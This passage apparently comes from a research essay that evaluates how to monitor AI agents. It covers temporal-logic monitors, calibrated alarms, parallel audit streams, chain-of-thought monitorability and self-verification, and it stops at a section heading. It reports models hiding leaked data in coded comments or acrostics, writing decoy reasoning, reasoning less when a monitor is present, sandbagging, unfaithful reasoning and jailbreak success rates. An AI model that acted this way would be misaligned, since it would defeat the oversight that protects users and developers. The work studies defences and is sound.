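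The login function from earlier has both kinds of fault. Once the line with the injection is complete, later lines can't remove the fault, but the missing password check isn't certain until the function ends, because the next line might still add it. The auditor's remark about failed logins is, strictly speaking, also a guess about code that hasn't been written yet.

Reasoning has the same problem. A proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction may begin by supposing that it is one, and an auditor that objects to every false statement would interrupt this valid proof on its first line. But the solver's arithmetic slips are wrong wherever they appear. This difference may partly explain why Su and colleagues found little substantive correction in mathematics, where a flaw often lies in the structure of the whole argument.

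Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, build monitors for agents on these ideas. They write each rule in linear temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid becomes

□(invoice → ◇paid)

At each step the monitor reports that the rule is satisfied, violated, or not yet decided. It reports a violation only when no continuation could satisfy the rule.

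To keep track, the monitor rewrites the rule after each step into whatever remains to be done. When an invoice arrives and no payment accompanies it, the rule becomes

◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid)

where ∧ means "and". There is now a payment outstanding, as well as the standing rule about future invoices. When the payment comes, the first part becomes true and drops out. If it never comes, the monitor carries the debt forward for ever and never gives the verdict "violated", as one would expect for a liveness property.

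A language model, the labeller, decides at each step which basic facts hold, such as "an invoice arrived", and an ordinary program does the logic. Alamdari and colleagues compared this method with language models that judged whole logs alone, using logs from three simulated settings: truck deliveries, a cooking game and simple science experiments. They scored each method with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a monitor catches most violations and most of its alarms are right. Over 40 runs, small labelling models combined with the program did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judging models a list of correct facts for every step didn't reliably improve their results, which suggests that their errors came from tracking the order of events rather than from identifying the events.

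A second experiment tested whether models could tell from artificial logs if event A occurred with event B somewhere after it. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy then fell nearly to chance. Frontier models handled this rule at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but when a rule had many branches, their accuracy dropped as the gap grew.

The first comparison favours rules that have an exact formal meaning, because its correct answers came from the same logic program with perfect labels. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. The program's verdicts also depend on accurate labels, and in the truck setting every model got more than one label in five wrong. Still, an audit stream is a language model judging a growing log by itself, and the audit models that Su and colleagues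 tested are small. Such an auditor may well detect a bad command but miss that an agent never did something it promised 300 steps earlier. If the audit stream supplied the labels and software kept the list of outstanding obligations, the two together might do better than either alone.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried to act before a violation. Their predictive monitor samples several possible continuations, three steps ahead, and estimates the risk as the share in which the agent breaks a rule. When the risk passes a threshold, the software intervenes. It may sample five alternative outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations, add a reminder of the outstanding rule to the prompt, or substitute a version of the model instructed only to comply. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these methods reduced violations without much loss in task performance.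 The extra sampling takes time and computation, but it can allow the software to intervene before an action when an ordinary monitor would have no chance to.

### Learning to judge a text before it ends

Nobody can write a temporal formula for "this reply helps someone build a weapon", so developers train a classifier to detect such faults from examples, usually complete replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a classifier does worse on partial replies. Zibakhsh and colleagues later found the same weakness in their built-in checker. Li and colleagues propose training on labels for both the whole response and individual tokens.

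The streaming content monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores on harmful and harmless replies) of more than 0.95, comparable to a monitor that reads the full text, after reading only the first 18% of the tokens on average. That is impressive for an external monitor, but it may not carry over to agents. A model that agrees to a harmful request often shows this in its opening lines. An agent may take 400 harmless steps and then delete a backup, and no monitor could detect that from the first 18% of the record unless the plan was already visible there.

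How a monitor treats ambiguous openings also affects its results. *ForeSight* (2026), which describes another early-warning method, uses as a baseline a language model that sees only a short opening from a reply and is told to prefer the label "safe" if the text is too short or unclear. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but an early "safe" may then reflect only a lack of evidence. The same applies to an audit stream that stays empty during the first few steps.

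A live monitor that checks every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the others, it will interrupt about 63% of safe runs that last 100 steps. A developer therefore has to set the alarm threshold based on the false-alarm rate over a whole run.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show a simple way to do this. An external model gives a safety score sₜ at each step t, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, they run the monitor on labelled examples and measure R(λ), the share of safe runs in which it would have raised an alarm at any point. With n safe runs and a target rate ε, they take the largest λ for which

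(n/(n+1)) R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

This procedure is called conformal risk control. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, for example, the threshold may produce at most 4 false alarms on those runs. If the number of safe runs, n, is below 19, no threshold can meet the target, because 1/(n+1) is already more than 5%. The procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the target on average over possible sets of safe runs. A stricter version, which needs more data, keeps it at or below the target for nearly all such sets.

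*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that calibrated live monitoring isn't new. Its own method abstains when there are too few examples to support the requested false alarm rate.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the rule on two models' step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each step. The calibrated threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps. A more elaborate statistical method caught more of them, but much later.

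The monitors caught most errors only when many false alarms were allowed. On Mistral's solutions, they caught more than 90% of the wrong ones when the target false-alarm rate was near 30%. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external score with Mistral's own confidence in its tokens, the monitors caught only about half. This is weak evidence about audit streams, because a written audit contains much more than token confidence, but it shows that a signal from inside the model can miss many errors even if it is available live and takes little computation.

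The quality of the score also made a large difference in tests on harmful content. The threshold rule caught nearly every harmful reply in Li and colleagues' dataset when it used scores from their token-trained monitor. With scores from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model, it caught fewer than 80% of harmful replies in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into misbehaving.

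Schirmer and colleagues also report a "detection delay", by which they mean the fraction of the output that the model has produced when the alarm comes. In a 1,000-step run with a fault at step 400 and a flag at step 430, this figure would be 43%, although the flag came only 30 steps after the fault. A false alarm at step 50 would score better, at 5%. Both their figure and the 18% from Li and colleagues are useful for deciding how much text a monitor must read, but an overseer can't use either to work out how long a dangerous command will run before a monitor flags it.

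An audit stream could use the same calibration if it produced a score. One candidate is the probability the model assigns to an empty slot in the audit stream, which should fall when there is something to object to. A developer could set a threshold for this score using runs known to be safe. The false alarm guarantee would hold only while the agent's work resembled those runs, and that might quickly stop being true if the agent took on a new kind of task or faced an attacker.

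### Holding an answer until the thinking catches up

The monitors described so far only raise alarms. An audit stream could also hold something back. Yakushev and colleagues tested the closest method to this, in which a model writes private thoughts alongside a public answer.

At the end of every paragraph, or after 20 thinking tokens if that comes sooner, the software adds a question to the thinking stream about whether the current thoughts are enough to write the next paragraph or formula. If the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the software pauses the answer until "yes" becomes more likely, while the thinking continues. After each check, the software hides the question from the model so that it doesn't disturb later reasoning.

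Yakushev and colleagues tested the safety of this arrangement with Qwen3-32B on 200 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's refusals. Another language model judged each reply and counted the attack as successful only if it produced harmful instructions someone could act on.

| Setup | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 6.5% |
| Thinking first, then answering | 12.5% |
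| Thinking first, with a safety instruction | 0.0% |
| Thinking alongside the answer | 10.0% |
| Thinking alongside, with a safety instruction | 0.5% |

The safety instruction, which tells the thinking stream to check the request before the model responds, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Parallel thinking without the instruction let through 20 of the 200 attacks, compared with 25 for ordinary thinking and 13 for no thinking. With the instruction, it let through one. A private stream that could pause the answer helped little until it was instructed to look for harm, which is some support for giving an audit stream a fixed role.

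The arrangement also saved some time. With the safety instruction in both cases, the median wait for the first token fell from 32.3 seconds to 22.2, and the total delay from 45.3 to 35.0. Most of the wait remains because the answer can't start until the check is far enough along; the model without thinking began its reply in a tenth of a second. In mathematics, where the thinking stream didn't have to check safety, answers often began within about five seconds with the same method.

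The instruction made the model only slightly worse at ordinary work. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94% to 93%. But mathematics problems are an easy test of false alarms, because hardly anything in them looks dangerous. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

How often the model pauses also depends on how the question is worded. When Yakushev and colleagues reversed the question, so that "yes" meant stopping to think, the model stopped more often, apparently because it had some preference for "yes" whatever the question was. Their smallest models also tended to give an answer before their thinking had reached one. A model that speaks too early can correct what it said, but an agent that sends a command too early may be unable to undo it, so a developer would do better to have ordinary software hold the command until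 it is cleared.

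## Whether the streams show what the model is doing

A developer can hold each command until the audit stream clears it, but the clearance is useful only if the stream's text has some connection to what the model is doing. Three properties matter here, and a text can have one without the others.

Text is legible if a reader can understand it, as with "Line 40 deletes the only backup". A note like "bk sole, rm ok, ref prior" might be just as useful to the model, but an overseer would have to guess what it means.

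Text is informative if it helps a reader predict what the model does. "Let me check this step carefully" is legible, but if the model writes it equally often before good and bad steps, it doesn't help an overseer predict whether the next step will be good.

Text is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. Suppose a user says she thinks the answer is B. The model picks B because she said so, but its reasoning gives an argument for B that never mentions her opinion. A reader could correctly predict the answer from this argument, but would wrongly expect the model to answer B to a user who favoured C.

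How faithful a stream needs to be depends on the fault the overseer is looking for. Anyone can check the remark about line 40 against the script, whatever made the model write it. Sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose) is much harder to check. A deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, so the overseer needs the stream to show the model's motive.

### Eight streams and a judge

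Su and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in their ten-stream models, which have 8 billion and 27 billion weights. The roles of the eight thinking streams are analytical thinking, checking and general scepticism, intuitive thinking, relational thinking, curiosity, free association, instinctual thinking and synthesis. The models learned these roles from the conversations that Claude Opus models wrote. Su and colleagues assigned roles mainly to check that the streams stay distinct, and they doubt that this particular set matters.

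One sketch illustrates the hoped-for result. A user asks an idle model "How old are you?", and six thinking streams react at once. One of them contains the words "genuine or test" when the visible answer has only reached "Well". The idea is that a monitor could pick up the suspicion of a test from this sub-vocalisation, even if the answer never mentions it.

To measure it, they ran three tests comparing each stream model with the ordinary model it came from. The judge, a small language model called GPT-5.4 mini, read either the visible answer or the internal text.

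In the first, the prompts came from earlier research on models that behave differently when they think someone is watching, and they contained explicit cues that the model was being monitored. The judge decided whether the reasoning discussed the monitoring, then whether the visible answer did. The two scores are how often the reasoning showed awareness of the monitoring and how often only the reasoning did.

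In the second, the judge read the model's reasoning in 50 invented scenarios about covert behaviour and chose one of six labels, such as "self-preservation" or "deceptive compliance".

The third used 50 everyday situations involving health, money, relationships, safety, law, emotions and parenting. Each came with one or two concerns that a sensible adviser would raise. For a question about extreme dieting, these were heart strain and electrolyte imbalance. The score is the share of situations in which at least one of these concerns appeared internally but not in the model's answer.

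The brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals. Su and colleagues treat a higher score as better in every row.

| Score | Ordinary 8B | Stream 8B | Ordinary 27B | Stream 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shows awareness of monitoring | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.90 (0.79–0.98) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Only the reasoning shows it | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 0.58 (0.44–0.72) | 0.78 (0.67–0.89) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) |
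| Judge picks the right label | 0.30 (0.18–0.42) | 0.43 (0.22–0.65) | 0.26 (0.14–0.38) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |
| Concern raised only internally | 0.07 (0.00–0.14) | 0.42 (0.30–0.56) | 0.06 (0.00–0.14) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |

Su and colleagues conclude that the stream models are "substantially more monitorable than their bases on all four metrics", but at 27 billion weights the second score falls from 0.78 to 0.74.

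### What the four scores measure

By the first score, the 8-billion-weight model's reasoning discussed the monitoring much more often after stream training, and the intervals are far apart. The larger model barely changed, because its ordinary chain of thought already discussed the monitoring in 90% of cases. This counts somewhat against the idea that a single chain of thought tends to leave out such suspicions.

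The second score is hard to interpret, because a model can raise it by being less open with the user and would score zero if it told the user everything it noticed. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the share of cases in which both the reasoning and the answer showed awareness. For the 27-billion-weight model, this share rose from 12% to 22% after stream training. So the second score fell partly because the model said more in its visible answer, which most overseers would welcome.

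The same problem affects the result about everyday concerns, where scores rise about six- or sevenfold, the largest proportional gain in the table. Two models might each notice a relevant concern in 45 of the 50 situations. If the first mentions the concern in its answer in 42 of them, it scores 6%. If the second does so in only 23, it scores 44%. Their internal reasoning is equally useful to an overseer, but the second model is worse at warning people. Su and colleagues report the share of hidden concerns, but not how often each model raised a concern internally or in its answer, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain comes from noticing more concerns rather than mentioning fewer of them.

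The stream models may have given less detailed answers than the ordinary models. Their training conversations averaged about 100 rows, and each row has room for one token of the answer, so the answers in them must have been short. In the tests, the stream models could write at most 512 rows, and so at most 512 answer tokens, while the ordinary models had 4,096 tokens to divide between thinking and answering. An 80-word answer about a crash diet has less room to mention electrolytes than a 400-word one.

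The label test has a different weakness. Su and colleagues compare its results with random chance, which is about 17% for six labels, but the labels are unevenly distributed: 23 of the 50 scenarios are about deceptive compliance, 8 about self-preservation, 7 about goal preservation, 2 about sandbagging and 2 about subverting oversight, and 8 belong to none of these groups. A judge that always answered "deceptive compliance" would score 46%, which is higher than the 44% the judge scored when given the 27-billion-weight stream model's reasoning.

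The judge may still have learned something, since nobody told it to favour one label and it did better than with the base model's reasoning. But it did better by 9 scenarios out of 50, and the intervals overlap. A table showing how often the judge confused each label with each of the others would help a lot. For instance, a model that pretends to comply to protect its goals could reasonably get either of two labels, and confusing those two would matter much less to an overseer than labelling the behaviour harmless.

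It's also unclear whether the correct labels describe the scenarios or what each model did in them. They probably describe the scenarios, because the label counts are the same for every model. If so, when a model behaved honestly in a scenario designed to tempt it into deception and the judge correctly found nothing wrong, the judge's verdict would count as a miss.

The interval for the smaller stream model is also oddly wide. The model's score of 0.43 and the interval's limits of 0.22 and 0.65 match 10, 5 and 15 correct answers out of 23, while the other scores in that row fit 50 scenarios. Perhaps the judge could only score 23 of the smaller model's answers. Su and colleagues say they drop unclear or empty items in the test of everyday concerns, but don't mention doing so here. If 27 scenarios are missing, the smaller model and the base model weren't compared on the same set of scenarios.

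### What the comparison leaves out

Even where the gains are real, the parallel format may not be the cause. The stream models, unlike the base models, were trained on thousands of conversations in which a Claude model filled eight columns, one of them explicitly for scepticism, with doubts, hunches and second thoughts. Perhaps any model trained on that material would write down more concerns, even in a single chain of thought.

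A fair control would be a one-stream model trained on the same conversations. Su and colleagues made this kind of control for another experiment in the same paper, which tested whether separate streams help a model resist malicious instructions. They trained an ordinary model on the same examples merged into a single sequence.

The judge also couldn't see the timing, because Su and colleagues gathered each stream into a block with its role as a heading and showed the judge the blocks one after another. This made the stream models easier to compare with ordinary ones, but timing matters because a thought in row 60 of a stream model can't have influenced an answer in row 40. If the model recommends the diet in row 40 and raises the concern about the heart only in row 60, the judge would have had no way to notice that the concern came after the recommendation. A concern raised that late is much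 less useful to an overseer who hopes to step in.

Finally, the experiment didn't test an auditor. The judge saw all eight streams together, and no result shows whether the sceptical stream contributed more than free association did. No stream had to catch another misbehaving. The tests didn't include the 1.7- and 4-billion-weight models that had an auditor. Another language model, not a person, read the streams in every test.

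The experiment makes it plausible that thinking streams contain readable remarks that the visible answer leaves out, but it provides little evidence on whether those remarks are faithful to what the model is doing.

### Writing from necessity and writing from habit

Researchers have argued for longer about whether ordinary chains of thought show what a model is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. They accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, where they found that models often use a hint planted in a question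 without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Both positions make sense when we consider why a model writes down its reasoning. A network can do only a limited amount of work in one forward pass, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to require written steps, it will appear in them.

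At other times the model could do the task without writing out its reasoning, but writes it out because training has made that a habit. This reasoning may still be candid, just as people can be candid about their plans when they don't need to describe them. But the task doesn't require it to be complete or true, and if the habit weakens, the model can work just as before while writing less of its reasoning down.

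The planted hints fall in this second group. A model doesn't need to write "the hint says B" in order to answer B.

### GPT-6 Astra

The newest measurements suggest that the need for writing out reasoning and the habit of doing so are both weakening in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial drop in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with earlier models. It attributes most of the drop to shorter, less informative reasoning and to a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing".

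In OpenAI's main tests, Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did. Some questions ask whether a planted change, such as a hint, affected the answer. Others ask which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean², which is

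(share of true cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly passed)

A monitor that detects 90% of cheating and passes 80% of honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero, so this score avoids the problem with the 46% guess.

Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less useful information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted on two of the tests. In one, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Astra, a frontier model, showed the same kind of unfaithful reasoning as in the earlier example about answer B, though nobody had instructed it to hide anything.

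Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI says Astra scored better on this test because it hid the violation badly, not because it was less intent on hiding it. A monitorability score can rise because a model hides things badly, and that improvement would disappear if the model got better at hiding.

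OpenAI also tested how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. It gave them ordinary test questions along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

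In that example, the text about the desk is legible but has nothing to do with the answer. A network can evidently write one thing while working out another, at least on a recall question, so a legible audit stream may not show what the model is doing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, measured how well it solves mathematics competition problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute estimated the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. When Astra did write out its reasoning, the institute found it generally understandable, but compressed and with more unclear phrases.

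Astra still could not hide everything. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem during a programming job and put the answer in the code. These problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It solved some of them, but a monitor that saw the full record and was looking for unrelated mathematics caught it every time. Sol nearly always failed on some problems that it could solve when it didn't have to hide the work. These results strongly support the argument from necessity, which holds that when a task needs written reasoning, even a model that is trying to hide that reasoning has to write something down.

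Monitoring a model's written reasoning works much less well when the task doesn't require the model to reason in writing. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy system. When Astra was told nothing about monitoring, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained none. A monitor with access to the full record still caught all of them.

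OpenAI stresses that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in its other tests. Both points are fair, but the unmentioned influence of the patient's opinion and the general drop in the main tests appeared without that instruction.

### How much can happen between words

Part of the dispute about Astra concerns its architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped transformers, which repeat some of their layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the method until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

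Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to measure this risk, based on a definition by researchers at Google DeepMind. The opaque serial depth of a system is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that never passes through readable text. A long chain of thought adds nothing to it, because every token in the chain is a point where the calculation passes through words. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

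depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, n is the number of tokens it can look back over, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a network with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 65,536 tokens. The depth is 60 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 4,860. Running the whole stack of layers twice per token would double it to 9,720. A model that passed its raw internal state from one step to the next instead of a word, for 1,000 steps, would reach nearly 5 million. According to Redwood Research, no openly available model that reasons in words exceeds 17,000.

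By this measure, parallel streams are fairly harmless. Every row ends in ordinary tokens, and Redwood Research counts text passed between agents as readable, so text passed between streams should count too. Ten full streams would make the network look back over ten times as many tokens, which in the example raises the depth about 5%, from 4,860 to 5,100. The Gated DeltaNet layers in the 27-billion-weight model raise the depth somewhat more, because they carry a running state that isn't text, but the model had those layers before it had streams.

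By design, though, the measure doesn't account for what the words turn out to mean, because Redwood Research wants companies to be able to calculate it before training starts. A model whose reasoning becomes garbled during training keeps the same depth. Low depth limits how much a model can work out in private, but doesn't make it write candidly about the rest.

Whether depth explains Astra's results is still open. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with the view that greater depth could be a significant cause of the lower monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. It has found that this control increases with the model's ability to work without written reasoning. Redwood's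 claim and OpenAI's claim about architecture are compatible, since Redwood's is about monitorability in general and OpenAI's is about control, but outsiders can't check either without knowing how OpenAI built the model.

### Where an audit stream falls

An audit stream seems to be mostly habit. The auditor writes remarks because its training examples contained them, and the solver can work without them. On the logic puzzles, the parallel models without an auditor were only slightly less accurate. If the model stopped making the remarks, or made blander ones, most of the work would get done just as well. On this view, adding an audit stream to a model whose chain of thought is becoming less informative would replace text that the model sometimes needs with text that it hardly ever needs.

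Su and colleagues would probably answer that this independence is the main advantage, because a stream used for nothing else leaves the model room to write down its concerns. This is reasonable as long as the model has no reason to withhold one, and it fits the rise in hidden concerns, if that rise isn't just an effect of shorter answers. But a model with room to write down its concerns may still not do so. When OpenAI prompted Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable in a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra seemed unable to, although prompting could make its reasoning less monitorable.

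The answer may depend on a thinking stream, such as an analytical stream that works through a calculation. A harmful plan that needed many steps would have to appear in one of the streams or be spread across several. An overseer should therefore monitor all of them, but expect the working streams to reveal more than the commentary when the misbehaviour needs planning.

If an audit stream contains the remark "line 40 deletes the only backup", a person or a program can check line 40, so the warning is useful even if the auditor was poorly trained. An empty or approving stream contains nothing comparable to check, so it is only weak evidence that all is well when the model can do its task without that stream.

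A developer could try to make the audit stream necessary for the task. For example, the mask could stop the task stream from reading a document directly and let it see only what the audit stream writes about it. The audit stream would then have to contain enough information about the document for the task to succeed. But it would also be part of the work, so there would be the same pressure to leave out whatever the work doesn't need, and it still wouldn't have to mention motives.

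### Tests that would settle more of it

Experimenters can change one stream and watch the others, which is harder to do cleanly with a single chain of thought. Three kinds of test would be particularly useful.

The first is to plant a fault and compare matched pairs. An experimenter runs the model to step 40 of a solution, makes two copies, and inserts an error into one of them. The auditor then continues in both. For any type of remark, the quantity of interest is

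P(remark | error) − P(remark | no error)

If the auditor writes "check the units" in 30% of the copies with a unit error and 30% of those without, the remark is uninformative about whether the error is present, however sensible it sounds. To test faithfulness, the experimenter would plant a possible cause of the model's answers instead of an error, for example by including a leaked answer key in half of the runs. Where the key changes the model's answers, a faithful stream should contain a reference to the key.

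The second test is to blank out a stream. The experimenter replaces everything in the audit stream with empty slots and measures how the task stream changes:

effect = log p(next task token | all streams) − log p(next task token | audit stream blank)

Suppose the model is about to write a delete command, and the audit stream contains a warning about the backup. If the command has a probability of 0.1 with the warning and 0.6 without it, the effect is about −1.8, and the warning is making the command less likely. If the probability is 0.6 either way, the warning has no effect on the command. It might still be correct and useful to a person, but it didn't help produce the behaviour. Su and colleagues already calculate something very close to this when they give extra weight to tokens that depend on other streams. Their models routinely see empty slots in training, so blanking part of a stream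 should disrupt them less than deleting a chain of thought disrupts an ordinary model.

Blanking can mislead because every token a model writes gives the network another place to store calculations, whatever the word is. A bland comment might therefore help the task through what the network computes while writing it. To check for this, the experimenter should also replace the stream with a paraphrase. If "this removes the last copy" has the same effect as "line 40 deletes the only backup", the meaning probably produces the effect. If only the original wording has the effect, a reader shouldn't rely much on the meaning.

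The third test swaps the task stream. Halfway through a run, the experimenter replaces the solution with a different one to the same problem and lets the auditor continue. A good auditor would start commenting on the new solution. If the auditor keeps approving steps that are no longer there, it has learned to imitate typical audits. The replacement could also come from a different model with the same hidden instruction, such as to do badly on purpose. If the auditor reports the sandbagging more often in its own model's work than in the other's, that would be some evidence that it draws on more than the visible text. If it does equally well on both, it is reading the record much as an outsider would, and an external monitor could probably do the same job.

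Su and colleagues have published their code and models, so other researchers could try blanking and swapping without training anything. The one-stream control would take more work, but not much by the standards of the field, because the original training run for the 27-billion-weight model used four graphics processors and went through the conversations twice.

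## Whether the auditor fails when the model fails

Whatever misleads the task stream may mislead the auditor too. For an overseer, the useful measure of an auditor's independence is its miss rate on the errors that the task stream actually makes:

m = P(auditor misses the error | task stream made the error)

Suppose the task stream makes an error in 10% of tasks. If the auditor misses 20% of those errors, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all tasks have an undetected error. If the auditor misses 70% of them because whatever causes the errors also affects the auditor, the share of tasks with an undetected error rises to 7%.

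The difference also affects how far the overseer can rely on a clearance. Suppose 90% of the work is sound before auditing, and both auditors clear 95% of the sound work. Of the work that the better auditor clears, 97.7% is sound, compared with 92.4% for the worse one. The worse auditor finds 30% of the errors, but its clearance should raise the overseer's confidence in a piece of work by only 2.4 percentage points.

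Running the worse auditor again wouldn't help much. Suppose 60% of the errors fall in a blind spot where it always approves them, and it misses a quarter of the others. Its miss rate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. A second check lowers this to 62.5%, and further checks can't bring it below 60%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this kind of limit and concludes that researchers must measure a checker's miss rate on the generator's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still approve the ones its generator tends to make.

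This is a problem for the planted-error test proposed earlier. The model was not inclined to make the errors an experimenter inserts, so the test would probably underestimate m. The experimenter should also run the auditor on the model's own mistakes, which an answer key can identify. Comparing the auditor's miss rate on those mistakes with its miss rate on other models' mistakes would help distinguish failures it shares with the model from a general lack of skill.

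### The same weights

If the network has learned that a dangerous drug dose is safe, both streams will probably treat it as safe. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors get through with six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether an answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers.

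Some of this was general leniency. To measure the rest, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing which model had written them. After allowing for lenient judges and for errors that would convince any judge, they found that a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

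Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

Medical images are a hard case, though. Jin and colleagues report that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. Checking an answer about a scan also takes nearly the same skill as producing it, but for many other tasks checking is easier. For example, checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 is much easier than finding those factors. An auditor with the same weights as the solver could reliably catch a wrong pair of factors, even if neither could find the right pair.

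Evidence also suggests that models often have the knowledge to correct an error but don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle identical errors in their own output and in outside text. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which covers errors that models left uncorrected in their own output despite having the knowledge to catch them. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced the average rate by 89.3%, which would bring it to about 7%.

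The best argument for giving a model a separate audit stream is probably that a model continuing its own text tends to carry on in the same direction. An audit stream might work like a permanent "Wait", prompting it to reconsider. But this would only help with errors the model can recognise, so it wouldn't help a model that can't tell two kinds of tissue apart.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested models as checkers on nine sets of problems. They define the benefit of a checker as

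gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the clearance example, the gain is 7.7 percentage points for the better auditor and 2.4 for the worse one. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Overall, checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, so logic puzzles are a relatively favourable test for an auditor.

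Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. The team found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2% from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Su and colleagues built their auditors from Qwen3 models. If the solver still checked itself after fine-tuning, it may have corrected the easy mistakes before the auditor could flag them, which would partly explain the auditor's modest effect on accuracy.

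Shared weights may also bias the auditor towards the solver's way of writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names barely reduced this bias. But in *UDA* (2025), self-preference ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, with some judges underrating their own answers. A developer would therefore have to measure it for the particular model that writes the audit stream.

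Jin and colleagues made checking with the same weights more reliable with a method called MirageCheck. The model solves the question again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either proposed answer. The first answer stands only if the fresh copy's answer supports it. MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also worked without the proposed answer.

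An audit stream could learn to generate narrow questions like these, such as "Does any other copy of this file exist?" But MirageCheck depends on hiding the proposed answers from the copy of the model that makes the observation, and an audit stream can normally read everything the task stream writes. A developer would have to block some of that access or send the question to a separate copy of the model.

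### Different models, similar mistakes

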